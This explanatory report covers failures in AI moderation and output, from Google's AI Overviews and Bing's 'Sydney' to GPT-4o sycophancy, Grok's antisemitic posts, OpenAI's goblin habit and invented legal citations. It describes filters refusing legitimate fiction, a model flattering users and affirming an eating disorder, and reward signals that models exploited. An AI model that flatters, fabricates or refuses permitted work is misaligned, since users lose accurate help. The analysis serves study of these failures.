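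The engineering view fits the historical images well. Photographs show what German soldiers looked like in 1943, so there was a right answer. Google could have caught the error by testing a list of historical prompts.

Training and scoring may explain how a sensible correction spread too far. If developers reward variety in pictures of dog walkers and never test pictures of Vikings, the model is unlikely to learn to treat the two differently. If they penalise offensive images but not needless refusals, refusing is always the safer choice. Raghavan's account is consistent with this explanation, but he doesn't say how Google trained or scored the system.

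The social view matters most for prompts that have no right answer. Suppose someone asks for ten pictures of nurses in a country where nine nurses in ten are women. Nine pictures of women would match the workforce, while five would avoid repeating a stereotype. Google can find out how many nurses are women, but it can't use that figure to decide which aim to choose. Its preference for variety was reasonable for a worldwide audience, but it would have been a choice about values even if all its pictures of Vikings had been accurate.

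### What blocked users can find out

Users often can't tell whether a refusal reflects a deliberate rule or a mistake. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined what 14 text and image generators, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, disclosed about their rules in late 2024.

| Disclosed in the tool's policies or support pages | Tools, out of 14 |
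|---|---|
| Rules on what the tool may generate | 13 |
| Statement that users are ultimately responsible for the content | 12 |
| Use of automated detection | 7 |
| Use of human reviewers | 5 |
| Way to report bad output, apart from copyright complaints | 5 |
| Clear way to appeal without legal action | 5 |

Most of the appeals covered only restrictions on a user's account, so someone whose poem or picture was blocked usually had no formal way to challenge the decision. The image generator DreamStudio advised users unhappy with a blurred image to try a different prompt. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 25 of 40 social media platforms explained how their existing rules applied to AI-generated material.

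Gao and colleagues also gathered 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation in six of the tools and analysed a sample. Users reported that the filters were good at blocking obviously malicious requests. But the filters also blocked some writers' historical and fantasy stories for violence, according to a University of Chicago summary of the study. Identical requests sometimes had different outcomes, and the explanations were often generic. One user was "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and ended up not using the tool. People with complaints are more likely to post, so the study can't show how often such problems occur.

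An earlier audit gives some support to the writers' complaints. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Mahomed and colleagues had GPT write 3,309 synopses of 100 popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation system flagged a substantial portion of the synopses, although millions of people watch such shows.

Proebsting, Anigboro and Crawford (2024) study how filters in generative AI suppress speech about identity, and ask "whose stories won't be told?" A novelist who writes about racist abuse may need words that can trigger a filter. If filters also flag the names of particular groups, writers from those groups could find it harder to tell their own stories.

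### Rules that a community can supply

Guard models that read a written policy offer a technical way to handle some of this disagreement. A traditional classifier learns only from labelled examples, so adding a rule requires retraining it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two openly available models that take the policy and the content together, reason about how the policy applies to the content, and return a decision, so a rule can be changed by editing the policy text.

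A school and a support group for gay adults could both use such a model. The school could ban a certain slur outright, while the support group could allow members to use it about themselves. With a traditional classifier, both would have to accept the same rule or pay for separate training. ROOST, an open-source safety organisation that worked with OpenAI on the release, says organisations "don't have to adopt OpenAI's rules and standards".

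The need for local rules varies with the harm. According to figures cited in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026), child sexual abuse material was illegal in all but 10 countries in 2023. Definitions of violent extremism vary between countries, and policies on hate speech differ widely between platforms.

Early results are promising but mixed. *SafePro* (2026) tested guard models on unsafe instructions for AI agents doing professional work. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, given a policy written for the test, did much better than Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories. But it was also larger than the Qwen3Guard model, so the written policy may not explain the whole difference. General-purpose models acting as safety judges did much better than either.

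OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of time and computing power. In some OpenAI launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that needs a closer check.

### Who writes the policy, and who can contest it

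A written policy transfers the decision to whoever writes it. OpenAI's announcement says that the developer "always decides what policy to use", which gives power to a forum's owner but not necessarily to its members. If the owner writes that jokes about accents are acceptable, Rater 5 is overruled again. If the owner publishes the rule, she is still somewhat better off than before, because a written rule is easier to argue against than a vote she never saw.

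Written rules also need interpretation, since a ban on "demeaning" jokes doesn't settle whether a particular joke is demeaning. OpenAI developed its method by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgements, so how those experts understand words like "demeaning" probably affects how the model reads other people's policies. In DICES, experts and ordinary raters disagreed on one conversation in three. A model's verdict may also hide how close the decision was. DynaGuard, a guard model that also reads written rules and was tested in *SafePyramid* (2026), must end its answer with "PASS" or "FAIL".

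Many developers lack the time or knowledge to write good rules. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) calls writing precise policies one of the biggest challenges developers face. The company released ready-made policies on six subjects, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges, written with advice from outside groups such as Common Sense Media. These could protect teenagers on services that would otherwise have no suitable rules. But if thousands of developers copy them unchanged, a few people will again decide what counts as harmful for everyone. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them.

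Better guard models could make appeals easier, because their reasoning can show which rule they applied and why. That reasoning now goes to the developer, who may or may not share it. A novelist whose chapter was blocked would need to see the explanation and reach someone who can overrule the decision. If many novelists had the same complaint, someone would also need the authority to change the rule.

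## Are bizarre answers faults, and what causes them?

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and users soon shared overviews that recommended eating rocks and adding glue to pizza. Raters may disagree about whether a joke is cruel, but people clearly shouldn't eat rocks. Most commentators treated these answers as faults, but Sarkar argues that they were the right answers for most of the people who asked.

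Retrieval explains the answers about rocks and glue, but not why Bing's chatbot declared its love for a journalist or why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. The best evidence on those two cases comes from the companies that built the systems.

### A satirical article and a forum joke

The technology writer John Gruber (2024) recorded the overview's answer to a user who asked "how many rocks should i eat". It recommended at least one small rock a day for the minerals and vitamins, attributed this advice to geologists at UC Berkeley, and warned that pebbles could get stuck in the large intestine.

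The advice came from The Onion's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), a satirical article that also suggests hiding rocks in peanut butter or ice cream. ResFrac, a geological software company, had reposted the article because its photograph showed a ResFrac adviser. Google's overview cited ResFrac's copy, so the joke appeared to come from a company with geological expertise.

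The glue answer was a response to a more ordinary search, "cheese not sticking to pizza". The overview suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. Ettinger, in the Daily Dot, traced this to an 11-year-old comment on the forum site Reddit. The commenter preferred Elmer's school glue but thought any non-toxic glue would work.

Google explained in *AI Overviews* that the rock question had fallen into a data void, where almost the only relevant page was satirical. It added that forums often contain useful first-hand advice, but some posts are sarcastic. Google also said that overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" because it built them to show only information that top web results support.

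By that standard, retrieval worked, because the system found a page that matched the question, reported its content and linked to it. The answer was supported but incorrect because the system did not recognize the page as a joke. According to One Foot Tsunami's *Warning* (2024), ordinary Google results also included the rock advice but showed the source more clearly. The overview kept the advice and removed most of the clues that it was satire.

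A harm filter had little to catch because neither answer contained a threat, a slur or instructions for a crime, and the glue answer specified non-toxic glue. Google found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene and otherwise prohibited content, so it doesn't measure how often overviews were wrong.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved the detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of search. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) describes a report that people who asked how much glue to put on pizza still got the same advice in June, in an overview that now cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. News coverage had given the system more pages that mentioned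 glue and pizza together. Fortune's reporters tried similar searches and got no overview.

### The case for the absurd answer

Sarkar distinguishes superficially correct answers, which are accurate, from discursively correct answers, which give people what they need for the conversation they want to have. Someone who has read about the rock answer and types the same question already knows not to eat rocks. They want to see the silly reply, laugh at it and perhaps post it. If Google has fixed the answer, the accurate advice disappoints them.

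An absurd answer becomes discursively correct in two stages. At first, one person expects and enjoys it privately. Once enough people repeat the search for the same reason, it is safe to assume that anyone who types the question wants to join in the joke. The answer then has to stay wrong, because people can't share a joke that works only occasionally. It also supplies anecdotes for parties and brings readers to news sites.

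The answer about eating rocks is funny or alarming only if people can picture someone who asks the question in earnest and then eats a rock. Sarkar thinks the people sharing the answer invent this naive user together. They must also recognise a little of themselves in the user, or the joke would be either implausible or cruel.

To explain why people play this game, Sarkar borrows an idea from the philosopher Robert Pfaller. Someone records a television programme, never watches it, and still feels some satisfaction, as if the recorder had watched it for them. They don't believe this, but an imagined onlooker might. Similarly, a person who searches for advice about rocks acts out a sincere search without meaning it. Sarkar also compares the people who share the result to a theatre audience that agrees to suspend disbelief together.

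He rejects three more familiar defences of absurd answers.

| Defence | Example | Why the answer is supposedly excusable |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A model says "strawberry" has two Rs | Models process chunks of text, so asking them to count letters makes little sense |
| Alternative context | A model says 9.11 is higher than 9.9 | The answer is right for software versions |
| Garbage in, garbage out | An overview recommends glue | The system accurately reported a bad source |

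All three defences assume that the user wanted an accurate answer. They therefore accept that the answer is wrong but blame the user for asking a meaningless question, giving too little context or searching poor material. Sarkar adds that the second defence is fragile, because explaining the context may not correct the answer, while slightly rewording the question without adding context sometimes does.

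He advises researchers to stop presenting such answers as examples of faulty AI. These examples take up space that real harms deserve and make serious examples beside them look frivolous. They also associate the search for failures with mischief, although more systematic methods exist, and they take the answers out of the context that gave them their purpose. Researchers can still study the answers as a social phenomenon.

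### Who wanted the glue?

Google's account supports this argument for the rocks, since almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. The glue answer is harder to explain this way. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* objects that asking how to get cheese to stick to pizza is a straightforward use of a search engine, and one Google had previously handled well. The first person to see the glue answer may have just been making dinner. Sarkar's theory explains why thousands of people repeated the search, but not why the system first gave that answer.

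An accurate answer can be better even when most people want the joke. Suppose that after the screenshots spread, 10,000 people search for how to stop cheese sliding off pizza, and 9,900 of them hope to see the answer that recommends glue. An accurate answer would mildly disappoint those 9,900, who can find a screenshot elsewhere, but the glue answer could mislead the other 100. Both groups enter the same query, so the system can't give each group what it wants.

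Sarkar concedes that less obvious errors can mislead people who lack the background to spot them, and he leaves those cases to later work. He presents his argument as a humanistic essay about a particular moment, developed between August and December 2024, and offers no measurements. A researcher could test it by asking people why they typed a question, or by comparing search volumes before and after an answer went viral. If searches rose from 100 a day to 10,000, about 99% of the later ones would probably be for the joke.

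His advice to researchers is convincing where they use viral answers to suggest how often AI fails, because people share the funniest answers and Google found that many of the screenshots were fake. But a ridiculous answer can expose a weakness that also produces believable errors. The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* gives a good example. When someone asked what colour highlighters the CIA uses, an overview answered "black", repeating a 2005 Onion joke that a reader could easily believe out of context.

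### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023, the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that he was not happily married and that it loved him, a claim that did not come from any web page. Roose (2023) withdrew his earlier praise for the product in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of public testing, offers two explanations for bizarre answers. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to reflect the tone of the user's messages, so a provocative conversation could produce provocative replies.

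Both explanations are plausible, because earlier messages stay in the prompt alongside Microsoft's standing instructions. In a hypothetical case where the instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each exchange adds 300, the instructions make up 77% of the text after one exchange but only 10% after 30. Share of the text is not the same as influence, but after 30 exchanges the model has far more strange conversation to continue. Microsoft wrote that it "believed" these were the causes, and it published no experiment to separate them.

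The first fix was to shorten conversations. In a second post under the same title, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It soon raised the limits to six and 60, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. A cap reduces confusion, but a chatbot can still mirror a hostile user within five exchanges.

Moderation caught only part of the behaviour. In a passage from Roose's report quoted by Townhall, the chatbot typed out a reply about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes before a safety filter appeared to delete it. The chatbot's declarations of love resembled no listed harm and reached Roose. Within days, according to a user's account in *I am Sydney* (2023), a new filter was substituting a scripted refusal for any reply in which the chatbot talked about itself. Microsoft could filter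 this behaviour once it knew what to look for, but doing so also blocked harmless questions about the product.

### ChatGPT's flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

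The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on approval, the reward for each reply is:

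(1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Suppose two changes each add 0.2 to the weight. A test of either change alone would show that training still favours honesty, but the two together would train the model to flatter.

OpenAI's automated test results looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well, and it now calls this the wrong decision.

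The company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on the Sunday night, three days after the release began, and restored the earlier model over the next day or so. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when its metrics are good.

OpenAI says it learned of the problem from early usage and user feedback, and doesn't mention any warning from a moderation system. Its safety tests had concentrated on malicious users, but flattery also affects people with no bad intent. A filter for hate or violence also wouldn't flag praise for a terrible business plan. Some replies came closer to the harms that moderation filters cover. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger. The reply reached the user, although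 a self-harm filter might reasonably have stopped it.

### Grok's instructions

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update containing "deprecated code", meaning old code that should no longer have been in use, which made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts.

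A fuller explanation from Grok's account, reproduced by Willison (2025), describes experiments to find which instructions caused the behaviour. Developers can do this by ablation, removing one line at a time to see whether the behaviour stops. The company identified three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reply like a human and keep things engaging, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which in a thread full of hate speech meant producing more of it.

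This account leaves some doubt about how accidental the change was. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions only days earlier, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The company removed that instruction on the day of the posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Old code may have restored the three lines by mistake, but xAI deliberately added the newer instruction, which encouraged similar behavior.

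Faulty instructions had caused bizarre answers before. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation.

Output moderation should have helped more in this case than in any other for which developers have published explanations. Praise for Hitler is explicit hate speech, which the better commercial filters detect fairly reliably. Yet the complaints came from X's users and the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. DW quotes a post from Grok's account saying that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", so if any such check existed earlier, it had not worked.

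### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of bizarre answers is also the least harmful. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

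Investigators found a clue in ChatGPT's optional personalities. The "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI also compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to the answers with those words. Nobody intended this, but the model learned to use the words because they raised its scores.

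The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. Mentions there rose during training by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only to Nerdy responses. OpenAI describes a likely feedback loop, in which developers reuse a model's answers as training examples, so a rewarded habit appears in the examples and becomes more common. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as mentions of frogs, most of which turned out to be legitimate.

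This is good evidence, though not a controlled experiment. To confirm the cause, OpenAI could train two copies of a model that differ only in the Nerdy reward and compare how often goblins appear in their outputs.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company also added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The changes to the rewards and data address the cause of the creature references, while the instruction suppresses them in the tool's answers.

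The goblin metaphors broke no rule, so there was nothing for moderation to catch. A filter that blocked the word "goblin" would also have blocked fairy tales. OpenAI found the pattern because users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to count how often they appeared.

### The choices behind the technical causes

In each case, the developer found a technical cause, or at least a plausible one. People had made choices that let it affect the answers, and a fairly simple test might have revealed the problem before release.

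| System | Choice | A test that might have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | Offer open-ended chat in a search engine | Long, provocative conversations |
| ChatGPT | Reward user approval, and launch despite testers' doubts | A measure of flattery that could block a launch |
| Grok | Ask for engaging replies that match a thread's tone | Replies in threads that already contain hate speech |
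| OpenAI's models with goblins | Reward a playful style | Word counts by personality, compared with the previous model |

These tests are easier to think of after a failure. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes months of testing in which experts tried to provoke harmful responses, but the company still did not fully foresee that people would chat with a search engine for entertainment. Engineers can do better by adding each failure to the next round of tests, just as Google could have tested Gemini's image generator on historical prompts.

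The flattery and the goblins also support the view that strange behaviour can result from how developers train and score models. In both cases, training strengthened whatever earned a high score, including habits nobody had intended to reward, so the choice of reward is especially important. OpenAI's engineers could measure how much users liked the April update, but the company's managers had to decide whether this approval should outweigh the testers' unease.

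All of this evidence is limited because companies wrote the accounts of their own products and outsiders can't rerun the training. A company may also prefer a technical explanation to an embarrassing one. OpenAI's account of the flattery is more credible because the company admits that it overruled a warning. xAI identified the lines that caused Grok's posts, but didn't say who wrote them or why Grok was meant to match the tone of whatever it was answering.

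## Do use and incentives explain the harm that persists?

Most of the bizarre answers resulted from companies' choices about what to reward or release. People outside those companies also make choices, such as whether a reader opens a link or a lawyer looks up a case. On the social view, harm will persist where people have little reason to check an answer or a company has little reason to correct it, even when the technology to check or correct it exists.

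### How often people open the sources

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded how 900 American adults used Google. Fortune (2025) reports that people who saw an AI summary clicked an ordinary link 8% of the time, about half as often as people who saw none. They clicked links inside the summary 1% of the time, according to Particle News. Google called the study's method unrepresentative. The comparison is also imperfect because Google shows summaries for only some kinds of question. Someone who just wants to know how long a film lasts might not have clicked on anything even without a summary.

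*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) closed this gap with an experiment on American desktop users. A browser extension removed every AI Overview for 374 randomly chosen people and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 people saw Google as usual. More than 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The two groups made 70,132 searches over two weeks.

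| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search, when Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click to a website, when Google produced an overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to websites per search, when Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews therefore cut clicks to websites by about 38%. A revised version of the study in June put the fall at 39.8%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The last row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups behaved almost identically there.

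Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to websites from anywhere on the results page, including the overview. In 72% of searches with an overview, the user opened no website from that page, so users can have compared the answer with a linked source in at most 28% of those searches. The true share may be lower, since people also open pages for other reasons.

People who lost the overviews and people who kept them were equally satisfied with their searches. But satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, because someone who never opens the source is unlikely to discover a mistake.

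The overview's position on the page seems to matter. Hiding an overview at the top raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made no difference. Google could therefore test the simple change of putting a few ordinary results first. This might not work, because Google chose where each overview appeared and may have placed overviews lower on questions that people would have researched anyway.

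Google has little financial reason to try it. Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on advertisements, although they measured those clicks less precisely. Publishers, however, could lose advertising income. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that overviews cited, and they mention a travel blog, The Planet D, that closed after its traffic fell by 90%. If publishers produce fewer good pages because they get fewer visits, retrieval will eventually have less to draw on, and data voids will become more common.

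### Fewer errors and fewer checks

More accurate answers could also lead people to check less, which would cancel part of the improvement. Suppose that a check always exposes an error, and that people choose at random which answers to check. Then:

unnoticed errors = error rate × (1 − share of answers checked)

| Invented example | Wrong answers | Answers checked | Wrong and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
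| Older system | 20% | 90% | 2.0% |
| Newer system, same checking | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Newer system, little checking | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Newer system, little checking, aimed at doubtful answers | 2% | 10% | 1.0% |

The newer system makes a tenth as many errors, but if checking drops from 90% to 10%, unnoticed errors fall only from 2.0% to 1.8%. The drop in checking cancels eight-ninths of the reduction that would occur if checking stayed at 90%.

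Checking less can still be sensible. One check in five finds an error with the older system, compared with one in 50 with the newer system. If a check takes two minutes, finding an error takes 10 minutes on average with the older system and 100 with the newer. Spending 100 minutes to find an error isn't worthwhile for film trivia, but it might well be for a nurse checking drug doses.

Engineers can reply that software should direct the few checks people still make toward doubtful answers. The last row covers a hypothetical case in which the system marks a tenth of its answers as doubtful, users check only those, and those answers contain half of the errors. This would nearly halve the number of unnoticed errors without anyone having to check more answers.

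Agarwal and Sen compared people with and without overviews, so their experiment can't show whether checking falls as answers improve. Lawyers are an interesting group because they have a professional duty to check what they file, and their opponents may check it too.

### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a document citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, appears in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin.

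Charlotin lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material, usually an invented citation. He includes a few decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed, and an entry may record a warning without a penalty. He invites readers to send him cases he has missed, but he doesn't try to count invented citations that no court discussed.

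Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database had 712 decisions at the end of 2025. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, reports that it had 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. The total tripled in less than a year, but this does not show that the error rate rose, because more people now use AI to write filings and judges may also have become better at spotting the errors.

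Vaquill AI counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The database only partly supports the explanation that these lawyers used a plain chatbot when a tool with retrieval was available. Most of the lawyers' entries don't name the tool used. Of the 117 that do, about 57 name ChatGPT or a GPT model, but 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools with retrieval. So some lawyers used retrieval and still filed false material, without opening the cases they cited.

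People without a lawyer often have less choice about using AI. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, points out that most Americans can't afford legal representation, so many rely on free or cheap AI tools. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, more than some earlier models. At that rate, a document with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one invented case (1 − 0.9343²⁰), or somewhat less if the inventions cluster. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but the free version is the relevant one for people who can't afford a lawyer.

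Liu and colleagues also tested automatic citation checking, the obvious engineering response. They planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them, with access to legal databases and the web.

| Planted error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
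| The quotation is inexact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The low figure for page numbers has an institutional cause, because free databases often leave out the official ones. The technical problem of reference failures, however, is close to solved. A court could run such a check when someone files a document and return the document if it cites a case that doesn't exist. But these figures measure only recall, so they don't show how often the checker flags correct citations. If it flagged many, clerks would have to look those up by hand.

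So far, courts have relied mostly on punishment, and some penalties have become heavier. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The largest sum in the American entries involving lawyers is $110,204, although the median is $3,000. UNC Law Library describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

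The rising count suggests that penalties have not stopped the problem, though it might have grown faster without them. One judge, quoted by Liu and colleagues, wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Ignorance of the risk does not always explain the problem either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. When told that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

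That case fits the social view well, since the lawyer had the knowledge, the training and a second chance. It also suggests a stricter default, in which a firm's software could refuse to file a document until someone has opened every cited case at the relevant passage. Lawyers could then no longer claim they forgot to check, though a careless one could still click through without reading.

### Consultancy reports

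Consultancies have made similar mistakes without an opponent to catch them. Deloitte partially refunded the Australian government for a report that had cost 440,000 Australian dollars, as Willison notes. KPMG followed in June 2026 with a report about AI that was full of hallucinations, as Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI...* (2026).

Whatever tools the writers used, an ordinary web search can usually show whether a reference exists, and it costs little compared with the price of the report. References probably go unchecked because the client pays for the finished document and may never open them, so the consultancy gains little by checking. An opposing lawyer has more reason to check citations, because finding a false one can win an argument.

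A refund makes carelessness more expensive only after someone notices it. A client could do better by using software to look up every reference before paying. This would catch works that don't exist, but someone, preferably a subject expert, would still have to judge whether the real ones support the report's conclusions.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Regulators intervened, and xAI restricted what the tool would produce. Output moderation could have prevented this failure, but retrieval could not, because the failure had nothing to do with factual accuracy.

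An image filter can't tell whether the person in a photograph agreed to the picture, as Narayanan and Kapoor came to acknowledge. But it doesn't need to if the company refuses all sexualised images of real people. Such a rule would block some pictures that their subjects had agreed to, a small loss compared with the harm to people who never agreed.

Google had already made a similar choice with Gemini's image feature in 2024. No filter stops every attempt to get round it, but a strict default was available well before the Grok case, and xAI's later restrictions are further evidence that limits were possible, so the lack of protection looks much more like a choice than a technical impossibility.

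A stricter default at xAI would not affect people who download an image model and run it on their own computers, where no company checks the output. But websites that host custom versions of such models can refuse to host any version built to imitate a particular private person. They can make that decision once, before anyone has used the version, whereas a chatbot's filter has to check every picture. The host's rule would be easy to evade if the same file were available elsewhere, so it would work best if all the large hosting sites adopted it.

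### Court rulings on false answers

Courts can change a company's incentives by making it responsible for what its system writes. A regional court in Munich did this on 28 May 2026 in a case two publishers brought against Google (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for the publishers' shop and the German word for "scam", Google's AI Overviews described dubious business practices and linked the publishers to unrelated companies.

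PPC Land reports the court's reasoning from the written judgment. German courts have long treated a search engine as a go-between, liable for other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court held that an overview is different because Google's system writes it in its own words. The overview in this case also contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The first source listed, a law firm's article, never mentioned the publishers. The publishers could not sue the law firm for a statement it hadn't made, so without a claim against Google they would have had nobody to sue.

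Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the overview read as a complete answer, with no indication that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if people had to verify every overview. In the experiment, most searches with an overview ended without a click to any website, which supports the court's view.

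A 2018 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines partly because they can't investigate the claims on other people's pages. The Munich court also pointed out that Google could compare an overview with the pages it was based on. Xu and colleagues automated this comparison for thousands of overviews. An automatic comparison would make some mistakes, but it should easily catch a claim about a company that the source article never mentions.

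The text had already changed before the ruling, so the ruling did not cause the change the publishers wanted. They complained on 2 February, and a similar overview still appeared on 10 February, but later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court issued its order anyway because the system might produce the false claims again, and each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. Google plans to appeal. It told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*), which gives little sign of a wider change to the product.

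Four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin sided with Google in a trademark case. A perfume company had objected to overviews that named its products alongside cheaper imitations. The court decided that Google was presenting search results in a new format and not using the trademarks itself. The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the two rulings are compatible, because the Berlin text stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them, while the Munich text went well beyond its sources.

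If higher courts follow this distinction, companies will have a legal reason to keep answers close to the pages they cite. That would reduce content failures, but would help less when those pages are false.

Other German courts have reached similar conclusions about responsibility. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists a Hamburg ruling against a chatbot's fabrication and a Frankfurt ruling that accepted Google's liability in principle. The Frankfurt claimant lost, however, because Google's overview was not false.

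A higher regional court in Hamm heard a case about a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had given two doctors specialist titles they did not hold. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that the court, as in a Canadian decision of 2024, refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. *When AI chatbots lie, companies are liable* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the court banned the false claims even though the clinic had already shut the chatbot down. Instead of shutting it down, the clinic could have stored its doctors' qualifications in a fixed list and had the chatbot copy from it.

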